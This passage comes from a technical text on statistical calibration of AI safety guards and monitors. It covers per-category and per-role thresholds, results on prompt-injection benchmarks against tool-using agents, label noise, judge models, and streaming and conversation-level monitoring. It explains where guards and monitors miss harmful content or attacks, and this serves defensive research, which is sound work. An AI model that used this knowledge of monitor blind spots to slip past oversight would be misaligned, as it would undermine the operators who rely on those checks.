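An operator can often spot such a problem by sorting the calibration misses by category. In a calibration set of 500 harmful texts, about 20 would concern recruitment, and about 10 of the 24 misses that the conformal threshold allows would be recruitment texts. Bounding the miss rate within a category still requires a separate guarantee for that category.

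### Calibrating within each group

The simplest method is to apply the conformal rule to each group separately, so that n counts only the harmful texts in that group. The rank argument still holds if a new harmful text from the group is exchangeable with the calibration texts from the same group.

To use these thresholds, the system has to know which group a new text belongs to. That is easy for languages, but nobody knows the harm category of a text before deciding whether it is harmful. There are two ways around this:

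- If the guard returns one score, the operator can use the lowest of the category thresholds for everything, which keeps every category within its limit. The category that the guard scores worst then determines the false refusals for all traffic.
- If the guard returns a score per category, each category can keep its own threshold, and the system flags a text when any score reaches its threshold. A harmful text gets through only if its score for its own category is too low, so that category's limit still holds. But false refusals can add up. With 13 categories that each flag 1% of harmless texts, the total can reach 13%.

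Group-wise calibration needs the minimum number of examples in every group. To limit the average miss rate to 5%, each group needs 19 harmful texts, so the 20 recruitment texts are just enough, and the threshold is the lowest of their scores. For a high-confidence guarantee that covers ten categories at once with δ = 0.1, the Bonferroni correction gives each category δ = 0.01, which raises the minimum for a 5% limit from 45 texts to 90. If a category makes up 4% of harmful content, a random sample needs about 2,250 harmful texts to contain 90 from that category.

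The operator can cut this cost by searching for texts from the rare category, since the mix of categories in the calibration data no longer matters. The mix in deployment doesn't matter either. If the missed-harm rate is at most 5% in every category, it is at most 5% overall, whether recruitment makes up 4% of harmful traffic or 40%.

### Why no guarantee can cover every input

Categories can be split further, for example into recruitment in Turkish, and then into recruitment in Turkish disguised as a job advert. The limit would be a guarantee for each individual text, so that any harmful text had at most a 5% chance of getting through. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) examines how close a method can come to this guarantee.

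Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had already shown that a method can't provide this guarantee exactly for every input and every possible distribution unless its predictions are useless. When the method predicts a range for a number, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, the range would have to be infinitely wide on average at almost every input.

The same reasoning applies to a guard. The calibration data look almost the same whether harmful traffic never contains a particular new text or contains it very rarely. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, and the calibration data don't reliably distinguish them, so the guard must flag every text outside the calibration set, including harmless ones, with at least 95% probability.

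Some methods assume something about the distribution, for instance that the outcome varies smoothly between similar inputs. These methods approach a guarantee for each input, but only as the amount of data grows without limit.

Barber and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the guarantee must hold for every possible group that makes up at least a share p of the inputs, say 10%. A crude way to get this is to tighten the overall limit on the miss rate from α to α × p. A group of that size with a miss rate above α would push the overall rate above α × p, so no such group can exist. For a 5% limit and groups of 10%, the overall limit becomes 0.5%. Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better than this.

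A guarantee is still possible for groups that the operator chooses in advance, and these groups may overlap. For example, a harmful text in French about weapons belongs to both "French" and "weapons", and the method that Barber and colleagues propose uses the more cautious of the two calibrations.

It can handle infinitely many groups if their shapes are simple enough, such as all the balls around points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For balls in a space with d dimensions it is d + 1, so text representations, which often have 768 dimensions, give 769. By the paper's theorems, a guarantee for all balls is then no better than the crude one if the calibration set has 383 texts or fewer. The paper's proof that the method works well would need over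 a million texts for groups of at least 10%. For a guard, a short list of named categories and languages is more realistic.

### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

The factor α × p also appears in work on AI agents, which act by calling software tools. A call to send an email has fields such as the recipient, body and attachments. Text from a web page may influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each kind of field, or role, its own threshold and its own limit. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text influenced a field. A violation is a field that an attacker changed and the system let through.

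Fields with the role "target", such as recipients and payment accounts, make up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on violations across all fields therefore allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields (1%/0.12).

To protect targets through the overall rate, an operator has to tighten the limit to α × p, here 0.12%. The proof compares two hypothetical cases in which the same share of calls contains one manipulated field and the detector returns the same scores. The manipulated field is always the email body in one case and always the recipient in the other. A system calibrated only on scores and average loss per call can't distinguish the two cases, so it behaves identically in both. To keep violations among targets at or below α when recipients are attacked, it must keep the overall rate at or below α × p in both cases. It then blocks many harmless fields even when nobody attacks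 the recipients.

Recruitment texts are 4% of harmful content, so covering them through the overall limit would mean lowering it from 5% to 0.2%. This requires at least 499 harmful calibration texts, whereas calibrating on the category itself requires 19 recruitment texts. A random sample would need about 475 harmful texts to include those 19, so the saving in labels comes from searching for recruitment texts deliberately.

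#### Results on recorded agent runs

Rahman and colleagues used recordings of six language models working through two benchmarks of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They randomly split the recordings into calibration and test sets 20 times. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 10% limit on the whole call let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while separate limits let through none. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o mini, the same 10% limit on the whole call gave an overall violation rate of 2.9%, but every attacked target field got through.

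The next table gives averages over the six models. "Refused" means the system rejects a whole call if it flags any part, and "reset" means it restores flagged fields to a trusted value.

| Defence | Attacks that got through | Tasks completed, refused | Tasks completed, reset | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
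| Conformal risk control, whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal risk control, per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The per-role method stopped every attack, but agents completed far fewer tasks and the system interfered with nearly a third of harmless fields. The comparison with the whole-call version is also uneven, because that version had a 10% limit and the per-role version had limits of 1% or 2% on high-risk fields. In a fairer test, Rahman and colleagues calibrated several single-threshold methods, including some that gave rare roles more weight, to a 1% limit on target fields. Each one either exceeded the limit, with violation rates as high as 21.2%, or let agents complete almost no tasks for at least one model. With the per-role method, violation rates were between 0.0% and 0.3%, and agents completed 9% to 15% of tasks.

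Much of the drawback comes from the detector, whose score ranked a manipulated target field above a harmless one only 71% of the time. The denominator of the violation rate also includes harmless fields, and in these recordings attackers had manipulated 85% to 94% of target fields. In ordinary use, where attacks are rare, a limit on that rate would be easy to meet without stopping many attacks. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this problem.

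They also tested the same fixed thresholds on eight new combinations of models and attacks, for which the certificate does not hold. Separate thresholds per role met a 2% limit every time, with or without the conformal correction, while a single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time. The improvement came from separating the roles, and the conformal correction added little until they recalibrated on the new data.

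#### Roles that are too rare

Passwords and other credentials were too rare for the method to certify a low limit for them alone. The calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 such fields, so the lowest limit it could certify ranged on average from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% limit possible. No credential violations got through in the tests, but the 1% limit is certified only for the pool as a whole. Credentials are a small share p of the pool, so their own violation rate could be as high as 1%/p. Pooling credentials across all six models would give about 91 fields, enough to certify a limit of about 3% with 95% confidence.

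Errors in the group labels also weaken the protection. Violations among targets rose to 1.9% when 10% of fields were given a wrong role, and to 4.5% when 30% were. The fixed single threshold did worse, at 4.1% and 9.7%.

### How wrong labels move the threshold

Group-wise calibration depends on correct labels as much as overall calibration does, and labeling errors can move the threshold λ in either direction. Suppose the calibration set has 99 harmful texts, the limit is 5%, and the seven lowest scores are 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.44. The threshold is then the fifth-lowest score, 0.36.

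| Labels | Lowest scores in the calibration set | Rank used | λ | Chance of missing a harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36 | 5th | 0.36 | 5% |
| Three harmless texts labelled harmful | 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18 | 5th | 0.18 | 2% |
| Three subtle harmful texts labelled harmless | 0.31, 0.36, 0.41, 0.44 | 4th | 0.44 | 7% |

With the three subtle texts missing from the harmful set, the guard breaks its limit, although the calculation itself was correct.

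The two mistakes can raise the missed-harm rate by different amounts. If a share f of the "harmful" calibration texts is really harmless, the true missed-harm rate can be at most α/(1 − f). With α = 5% and f = 10%, that is 5.6%. If the labellers overlook a share g of harmful texts, the guard might miss all of those, and the bound becomes α(1 − g) + g. With α = 5% and g = 10%, that is 14.5%. More calibration data labelled in the same way don't help, because the share of mistakes stays the same.

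The guarantee still holds if labellers miss harmful texts at random, regardless of the guard's score. This condition probably rarely holds, because labellers tend to overlook coded language and harm that depends on context, and guards tend to give the same texts low scores. The problem may be worse if another language model does the labelling, because it may have learned from similar data and miss the same texts as the guard.

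### What it costs to correct an imperfect judge

Operators often use a language model as a judge because people are too slow and expensive to label tens of thousands of texts. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test a failure rate with such labels, for example whether fewer than 5% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe. People label a small sample, and the judge labels the same sample and a much larger one. The small sample gives estimates of two rates: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real failures that the judge reports, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of good replies that it wrongly reports. If the true failure rate is R, the judge will on average report a rate of

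FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

The test therefore compares the failure rate measured by the judge with FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α instead of α. Suppose a judge detects only half of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If the true failure rate is 8%, the judge flags 4.9% of replies, which appears to meet a 5% limit. The corrected limit is 3.45%, so the test correctly does not certify the model.

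Since the judge's TPR and FPR are themselves estimates, the test subtracts a margin for sampling error, which is large when there are few human labels. Suppose there are 1,000 human labels, of which 50 are failures, and 10,000 judge labels, with a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 4%, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence. To pass the test, the failure rate measured by the judge has to be below about 7.2%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 3.7%. A similar test on the 1,000 human labels alone would certify a measured rate of up to about 3.9%, so using the judge is slightly worse. With an FPR of 1%, the corresponding true failure rate rises to about 4.2%, and the judge is worth using. When failures are rare, nearly all replies are good, so a small uncertainty in the FPR can outweigh the benefit of the larger sample.

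Feng and colleagues prove a general condition for when the judge helps. Consistent with this condition, the corrected test beat human labels alone when the judge was good in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. A test that knew the judge's exact error rates would always do better, and they call this difference the "oracle gap". Prediction-powered inference, a rival method that uses the judge's labels without modelling its two error rates, usually had more power than their test. They accept the lower power because their test shows how good the judge is.

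Their claim to control errors at finite sample sizes is too strong, because the theorem has error terms that disappear only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the underlying normal approximation can be inaccurate when failures are rare, which is usual for a safety filter, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

The method also tests a rate and does not choose a threshold. An operator could run the test for each candidate λ inside learn-then-test to limit the share of all traffic that is harmful and gets through. Limiting the missed-harm rate is harder because the judge's mistakes also affect its denominator, the number of harmful texts.

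### When the annotators disagree

The correction assumes the human labels are correct, but people often disagree about harm. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) builds this disagreement into a conformal moderation system. It uses public comments from 2015 to 2017 that had at least ten annotators each, split into 315,685 for training, 33,611 for validation and calibration, and 38,855 for testing. On most of these comments, at least a fifth of the annotators voted against the majority.

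In one study, researchers trained a small language model to predict two things about each comment: whether the majority of annotators called it toxic and how much the annotators disagreed. They then used conformal prediction to produce a set of possible labels, meant to include the majority's label 90% of the time, and a range for the disagreement. A comment went to a human moderator if the set contained both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the predicted disagreement was above a level the moderators chose.

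Training the classifier on disagreement helped only a little, raising its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 71.6 to at most 72.5. The classifier alone would have mislabelled 41% of the comments whose prediction set contained both labels, or 42% with the extra training, so nearly three in five of these reviews went to comments it had already labelled correctly.

The ranges for disagreement were between 0.52 and 0.86 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, too wide to be of much use. The narrowest contained the true value only 79% of the time, below the 90% target.

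The sets included the majority label for about 90% of test comments, but this figure is marginal, meaning it is averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments. Toxic comments made up about 39% of the data, so with a 10% overall error rate, up to 26% of them could have been wrongly cleared. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each class, which should prevent this, but they report its coverage only for both classes together. They did not test the system on traffic where toxic comments are rare, as they are in practice.

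A certificate based on majority votes guarantees agreement with the majority of a particular group of annotators. If most annotators see nothing wrong with a comment that members of the targeted minority find threatening, the comment is labelled harmless, and calibrating separately for each group doesn't change the label. More annotators would make the labels more reliable, and Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 12 to 15 per text. At 12 each, the 299 harmful texts needed for a 1% limit with 95% confidence would require almost 3,600 judgements, plus those for texts that turn out to be harmless.

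An operator who keeps the individual votes could also use them in place of a majority label. The loss for a missed text would be the share of annotators who called it harmful, such as 0.25 if 3 of 12 did. This loss never exceeds 1 and never falls as the threshold rises, so conformal risk control can bound its average. As with severity weights, a limit on that average has to be well below the average share of harmful votes to have much effect.

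## Guarantees for whole conversations and streamed output

The rank argument gives a guarantee for one decision about one new text. A guard on a chat assistant makes many decisions about the same user, because it may score every turn of a conversation, or every sentence or token of a reply as the model writes it. It usually acts on the first alarm. The operator therefore has to choose whether to measure the error rate per token, reply, conversation or user.

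### How errors add up

Suppose the guard flags 1% of harmless turns and a harmless conversation has 20 turns. If the scores of different turns were independent, the guard would flag at least one turn in 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, of harmless conversations. Real turns share a topic and a user, so their scores are dependent. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each turn, which is 20%. It can be as low as 1%, if the guard flags every turn of 1% of conversations and no turn of the rest. For a reply of 500 tokens and a rate of 1% per token, the sum is 500%, which is above 100% and so gives no useful bound.

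For missed harm, the effect depends on what the system does after an alarm. Suppose the guard independently misses 5% of harmful turns, and a conversation contains ten of them. If the system ends the conversation at the first alarm, harmful text gets through only when the guard misses the first harmful turn, which happens 5% of the time. If the system removes the flagged turn and lets the conversation continue, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gets through.

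*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often guards wrongly flag a safe reply at any point while the model is still writing it. The table shows results for five of the guards on StreamSafe, the paper's own benchmark, in which the guard also reads the model's reasoning. The last column gives the F1 score when the guard judges only the finished reply.

| Guard | Safe replies flagged at some point | F1 on finished replies |
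|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 45.4% | 95.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.2% | 95.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 27.1% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4% | 95.8% |

A guard that flagged 45% of safe finished replies could hardly reach an F1 of 95% unless the test set contained very few safe replies, so most of the false alarms probably came from unfinished replies. Repeated checks explain part of this. The other likely reason is that the first four guards learned to judge finished replies and do badly on fragments. GPT-5.5 raised few false alarms, but it caught only 19% of unsafe replies by the first sentence, while WildGuard caught 48%.

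Some streaming guards also make the first alarm final. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes its verdict as latched, meaning that once a reply triggers the rule, it stays labeled unsafe whatever follows.

### Calibrating on the most alarming score

The operator can avoid adding up errors by treating the whole conversation as one example. For a conversation with turn scores s_1, …, s_T, let

S = max( s_1, …, s_T ).

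The guard raises an alarm at some point in the conversation exactly when S ≥ λ, so the conformal rules apply to S as they do to the score of a single text. To limit false alarms, the operator records the highest score in each of n harmless conversations and applies the mirror rule to these scores. To limit missed harm, the operator applies the rule for missed harm to the highest scores from n harmful conversations.

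The proof requires whole conversations to be exchangeable, but it allows any dependence between the turns within one, including later turns responding to earlier ones. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that standard conformal methods don't directly cover such sequences, and that calibrating each step better doesn't guarantee calibration for the whole sequence. Taking the maximum avoids this problem by reducing each conversation to one number.

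A guarantee for the whole conversation requires a stricter threshold. With 20 independent turns and a limit of 1% per conversation, the guard may flag only 0.05% of harmless turns. If the scores of harmless and harmful turns follow bell curves of the same width, three standard deviations apart, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless turns catches 75% of harmful ones, while one that flags 0.05% catches 39%. However, the guard has more than one chance to catch a conversation with several harmful turns.

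The bound also averages over conversations of all lengths, and long ones have more chances of a false alarm. An overall limit of 1% would allow a rate of 5% among the longest fifth of conversations. The guard can't use a separate threshold for long conversations, because a conversation's length is unknown at the start. It could instead subtract from each score an allowance that grows with the turn number, provided that the operator fixes the allowance before calibration.

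The same scheme covers guards that require several high-scoring tokens in a row, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, which requires two. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the operator takes the lower score, then uses the highest of these as the reply's score. The reply triggers the rule exactly when this score reaches λ.

A per-conversation guarantee does not bound a user's risk of a false alarm across many conversations. Someone who has 100 harmless conversations a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one that year. The guarantee also covers a conversation only up to its first alarm. If the system blocks a turn and the user rewords the question, the rest of the conversation may no longer resemble the calibration conversations.

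### One threshold for red-teaming conversations and streamed replies

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of calibration on harmful content. Its monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score reaches λ. The paper sets λ with conformal risk control, which gives an average guarantee, and with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which gives a high-confidence one. Both methods calibrate on safe sequences and count at most one false alarm per sequence, however many steps reach λ.

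They reported the share of safe sequences flagged at any step, the share of unsafe sequences caught, and the delay. The delay is the average fraction of a caught unsafe sequence that the monitor had processed when it raised the alarm.

One dataset consisted of multi-turn conversations between an Anthropic model and red-teamers, people hired or asked to provoke harmful answers. The label was a rating of whether the attack succeeded. After each turn, Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, scored the conversation so far. The other dataset, FineHarm, has single replies to single prompts, which were scored by a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge harmfulness token by token. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li et al., 2025), which introduced the dataset and the token-level monitor, reports an F1 above 95% after the monitor has seen, on average, the first 18% of a reply.

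False alarms stayed within the limit on both datasets. The share of unsafe sequences caught was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to the scorers, since the FineHarm model was trained on that dataset's training data, while Llama Guard, which scored the conversations, wasn't trained to judge conversations in progress. The results therefore don't show that streamed replies are easier to monitor than conversations.

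The red-teaming false-alarm rate also applies narrowly, because the "safe" conversations were mostly failed attacks. A threshold calibrated on them is valid for similar failed attacks. Ordinary conversations would probably trigger fewer alarms, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

#### Limiting missed detections

In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues instead limit the share of unsafe sequences that never trigger an alarm. They calibrate on unsafe sequences only and choose the most permissive threshold that meets the limit. They tested this on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, where "unsafe" means the final answer is wrong. The missed-detection rate stayed within the set limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms. They did not test the method on harmful content.

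An alarm on the last token counts as a detection here, even if the user has already read everything. The delay is measured, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. An operator could instead use a loss closer to the real damage, such as the fraction of the harmful passage that the user sees before the alarm. Conformal risk control applies to this loss because it lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as the threshold λ rises, since a higher threshold can't make the alarm come earlier. The calibration data would need a label for where the harm begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses such labels in training and calls this point the onset.

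The damage also depends on how the system displays the text. Yu and colleagues' guard holds back each sentence until it passes the check, while the main model writes the next one. The user waits for the first sentence but sees only checked text.

### Letting evidence accumulate

A single threshold reacts only to the most alarming step, so a conversation in which every turn looks slightly suspicious may never trigger it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) combines the evidence from all steps so far. The paper studies AI agents whose tasks end in a right or wrong answer, but the method works the same way for distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones.

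The method resembles the betting bound for graded losses, but here the gambler bets that a conversation is harmful. After each turn, the gambler multiplies the capital, which starts at 1, by

(probability of this score in a harmful conversation) / (probability of this score in a harmless one),

where both probabilities take the earlier scores into account. In a harmless conversation these bets are fair, so whatever the capital is now, its expected value after the next turn is the same. Statisticians call such a sequence a test martingale. An e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers that never rises above some test martingale, so the gambler's capital is itself one.

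As with the betting bound, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α in a harmless conversation is at most α. This is Ville's inequality. Suppose α is 0.05 and the gambler stops on reaching 20. Because the game is fair, no stopping rule can raise the average final capital above the starting capital of 1. If the gambler reached 20 in more than 5% of harmless conversations, those conversations alone would push the average above 1.

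Suppose a guard returns only "high" or "low", and it returns "high" for 10% of turns in harmless conversations and 30% in harmful ones, independently from turn to turn. A "high" multiplies the capital by 3, and a "low" multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. With a 5% limit, the alarm is raised when the capital reaches 20. Three highs in a row bring it to 27, and three highs and one low bring it to 21. A single threshold could only flag the first "high" or flag nothing, and 88% of harmless conversations with 20 turns contain at least one "high".

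This guarantee is valid at any stopping time, so the operator can check after every turn and use the scores so far to decide whether to stop or continue. It requires no maximum length and no correction for the number of checks. A threshold calibrated on the highest score from each whole conversation also allows a check after every turn, but its guarantee assumes that new conversations are generally as long as the calibration ones.

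#### What E-valuator does when the probabilities are unknown

The gambler needs to know both probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio between them by training a simple classifier for each step on part of the calibration data. If the estimates are wrong, the bets may be unfair, in which case Ville's inequality doesn't apply. This happened in tests by Schirmer and colleagues, where the method with the threshold 1/α exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on mathematics solutions by Mistral 7B, a small language model.

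Sadhuka and colleagues' main version therefore replaces the threshold 1/α. It records the highest capital that each successful calibration sequence reached and sets the threshold from these values, using the same order-statistic rule that gave a high-confidence guarantee for single texts. The guarantee then comes from calibration on whole sequences, with betting used only to produce a better score, and it no longer holds for sequences of any length.

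The result also gives an average guarantee. The overall false-alarm rate is at most α + δ, since a bad calibration set occurs with probability at most δ. The experiments set α to 90% of the desired limit and δ to the remaining 10%. For a 5% limit, this split requires at least 116 successful sequences, whereas a plain conformal threshold needs 19.

E-valuator was tested on six datasets of mathematics and question answering, none of which involved harmful content. The table shows the results on the question-answering set HotpotQA with a limit of 40%. All four methods started from the same scores, which estimate the agent's probability of success.

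| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the raw probability falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Ville's threshold, with a randomized last step | 41% | 84% |
| One calibrated threshold on the raw scores | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught twice as many failures as the single calibrated threshold, but the single threshold was also far below its limit, probably because of tied scores. The scorer for the tool-using agents, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote its probability as text, as the language models in the email trial did. Some of E-valuator's advantage may therefore come from breaking ties.

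Schirmer and colleagues used scorers with continuous probabilities, and the methods' results were much closer to each other. The calibrated version of E-valuator caught the most unsafe sequences on the red-teaming conversations, while the single thresholds caught the most on FineHarm. For a guard with fine-grained scores, a single threshold seems a reasonable first choice, since it needs no extra models and uses all the calibration data to set λ.

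The two groups disagree about which methods detect failures sooner. Sadhuka and colleagues report that, at a 30% limit on a mathematics dataset, E-valuator ended failing attempts after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues, using other models on the same dataset, found that the single thresholds raised alarms earlier. Their measure of delay includes only the sequences that a monitor catches, so a monitor looks slower if it also catches difficult cases late.

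Schirmer and colleagues also claim that sequential tests can limit only false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues say in a footnote that swapping the two hypotheses can limit missed detections. This is possible, but the gambler then bets that the conversation is harmless, and the monitor clears the conversation once the capital is high enough. Conversations that it never clears count as flagged, so this version can clear a conversation early but cannot raise an alarm early.

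### Checking claim by claim and rewriting

An alarm need not end the reply. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, a method presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, delete the offending passage and let the model try again. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes until a claim seems complete, which the algorithm infers from a high probability of a full stop or line break and a minimum length.
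2. The guard scores the text so far. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the highest score for a harm category by more than a set margin, the algorithm deletes the latest claim and the model writes it again.
3. If the model makes no progress after many attempts, the algorithm disturbs the model's stored internal state, for instance with random noise, to get a different continuation.

Kang and colleagues treat the whole reply as the unit, so the certificate remains valid however many checks are made within it. The loss is the guard's estimate of the probability that the finished reply is unsafe. The algorithm answers a set of calibration prompts, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound converts the average loss into an upper limit on the expected loss. They use learn-then-test to choose among several settings of the algorithm.

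The proof of their first theorem supports the claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration prompts and the model's random choices in answering them, the average loss over new prompts and new replies is below the limit. An average of 0.10 could still mean that the guard judges one reply in ten certainly unsafe. The theorem's printed wording appears to mean instead that each new reply has a loss below the limit with probability 1 − δ.

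Kang and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests from the AdvBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks, using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and adding text optimized to make each model comply. With a limit of 0.10, the measured loss stayed below the limit in every setting they tested, and a wider margin in step 2 reduced the loss further. The method had a lower loss than the alternatives, including generating ten replies and keeping the safest. It took under 5 seconds per prompt when the guard reused its earlier computations, compared with more than 40 seconds for generating ten replies.

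#### What rewriting does to the guard's mistakes

Another theorem is wrong in general. It states that, without step 3, the algorithm produces each reply exactly as often as the original model would if one discarded every reply the guard rejects. Suppose the model starts with opening A or opening B equally often, and the guard accepts every continuation of A but only a tenth of those of B. If one discarded whole replies, 91% of the remaining replies would start with A. Kang and colleagues' algorithm only rewrites the latest claim, so once the model has started with B, the algorithm keeps trying continuations until one passes, and B remains as common as A.

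Rewriting also gives the guard repeated chances to make a mistake. Suppose 90% of the model's attempts after opening B are harmful, and the guard misses 5% of harmful attempts and accepts all harmless ones. If the system stopped at the first alarm, a harmful claim would get through 4.5% of the time. If the model retries until the guard accepts something, the accepted claim is harmful 31% of the time. Calibration on finished replies could detect this effect if people labelled the replies. The C-SafeGen certificate can't, because its loss comes from the same guard that already accepted the text.

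The conference abstract of *C-SafeGen* also mentions a version that handles prompts arriving one after another and controls the risk only in the long run. The full paper does not include it.

### When the score separates poorly

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that if successful and unsuccessful sequences have the same distribution of scores, no test based on the scores can beat random guessing. A monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms would then catch only about 5% of harmful conversations, even though its guarantee would still hold. The scores in the red-teaming experiment were far more informative, but the monitors still missed more than a fifth of the successful attacks. The false-alarm guarantee does not limit the share of attacks missed.

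Schirmer and colleagues measured how much the scorer matters by replacing a model trained to check mathematical steps with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which requires no separate checker. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the trained checker caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the confidence signal caught about half. Accumulating evidence did not close the gap, since both versions of E-valuator also lost power with the confidence signal.

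An operator can limit misses instead, but a poor score then leads to many false alarms. The operator needs labelled safe and unsafe conversations to check before deployment whether both rates are acceptable. C-SafeGen doesn't reveal a weak guard in this way, because the guard supplies both the alarms and the loss. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guard's quality. If the guard gives a dangerous reply a 3% probability of being unsafe, that reply adds only 0.03 to the total loss in both calibration and testing.

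## Exchangeability and what it asks of the data

A weak guard can have a valid certificate. But if the calibration examples and the new ones are not exchangeable, the certificate can be false even for the best guard, and the calibration data may contain no sign of the problem.

### Exchangeable but not independent

Write Z_1, …, Z_n for the calibration texts and Z_{n+1} for the new one. The n + 1 texts are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution:

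( Z_1, …, Z_{n+1} ) and ( Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1) ) have the same distribution for every reordering σ.

Someone who received the texts without their dates could then only guess which one came last.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable texts need not be independent. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives an example with two numbers that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each. The numbers are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But they are not independent, because the second number is 0 with probability 1/2 overall and 3/4 when the first is 1.

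Harmful texts can also be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose that most harmful traffic is blatant in some months and subtle in others, depending on what is circulating online. Within a month, each text is evidence of what the others are like, but their order doesn't matter. The calibration and deployment texts are therefore exchangeable if the operator calibrates and deploys in the same month, but may not be if deployment comes a month later.

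The rank argument uses exchangeability only once, to show that the new text's score is equally likely to hold any place in the sorted list of n + 1 scores, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

Only the scores need to be exchangeable. If a guard scores British and American spelling alike, a change in the share of British users does not break exchangeability. But the scores must be exchangeable given whatever the guard learned in training. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this holds if the training, calibration and new texts together form one exchangeable collection. Suppose instead that a company trains its guard on 4,000 prompts from a red-teaming exercise and calibrates on another 500 from the same exercise. The guard was not trained on those 500, but it was trained on many like them, so it will probably score them higher than harmful prompts from ordinary users.

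### How a guard deployment breaks the premise

#### A benchmark in place of live traffic

Before launch, an operator has no live traffic, so the obvious source of harmful texts is a public benchmark. If benchmark prompts state their intent more plainly than real users do, they score higher, so λ is set too high and the guard's miss rate exceeds the certified limit. If the benchmark consists of elaborate attacks, λ may be lower than necessary, which causes more false refusals.

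The operator usually can't tell in advance which of these will happen. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) make the same point about prediction intervals, which can become too narrow or too wide when the data drift.

A pilot can prevent this mismatch. The guard scores real traffic without blocking anything, and people label a random sample of it.

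#### Many prompts from one template

Calibration sets for attacks often contain many variants of a few ideas. Suppose 500 harmful prompts come from 25 attack templates with 20 variants each, and the guard gives all variants of a template the same score. For a 5% limit, the conformal threshold is the 25th-lowest score, which belongs to the second-lowest template. A prompt from a new template scores below that threshold with probability 2/26, or 7.7%, which exceeds the certified 4.99%.

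The high-confidence guarantee does worse. With δ = 0.1, the order-statistic rule sets λ to the 19th-lowest score, which here is the score of the lowest-scoring template. This threshold has a 28% chance (0.95^25) of missing more than 5% of harmful traffic, compared with the 8.6% that the binomial formula gives for 500 independent prompts.

Variants rarely have identical scores. Under a standard formula from survey sampling, n prompts in groups of m are roughly equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts, where ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same group. For example, 500 prompts in groups of 20 are equivalent to about 104 independent prompts if the correlation is 0.2, and about 48 if it is 0.5.

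The rank argument can hold even when prompts are dependent. If live traffic consisted of the same 25 templates in the same proportions, a new prompt would be as likely as any other to hold a given rank. The argument fails here because the next prompt comes from a template or user missing from the calibration set.

The simplest fix is to keep one randomly chosen prompt per template. The 25 remaining prompts are just enough for a 5% average guarantee, with λ set to the lowest score and a 3.8% chance of a miss. The high-confidence guarantee requires 45 templates. Angelopoulos and colleagues also point to conformal methods that use several examples per group. With one prompt per template or per user, however, the error rate counts every template or user equally, so someone who sends ten thousand harmful prompts counts the same as someone who sends one.

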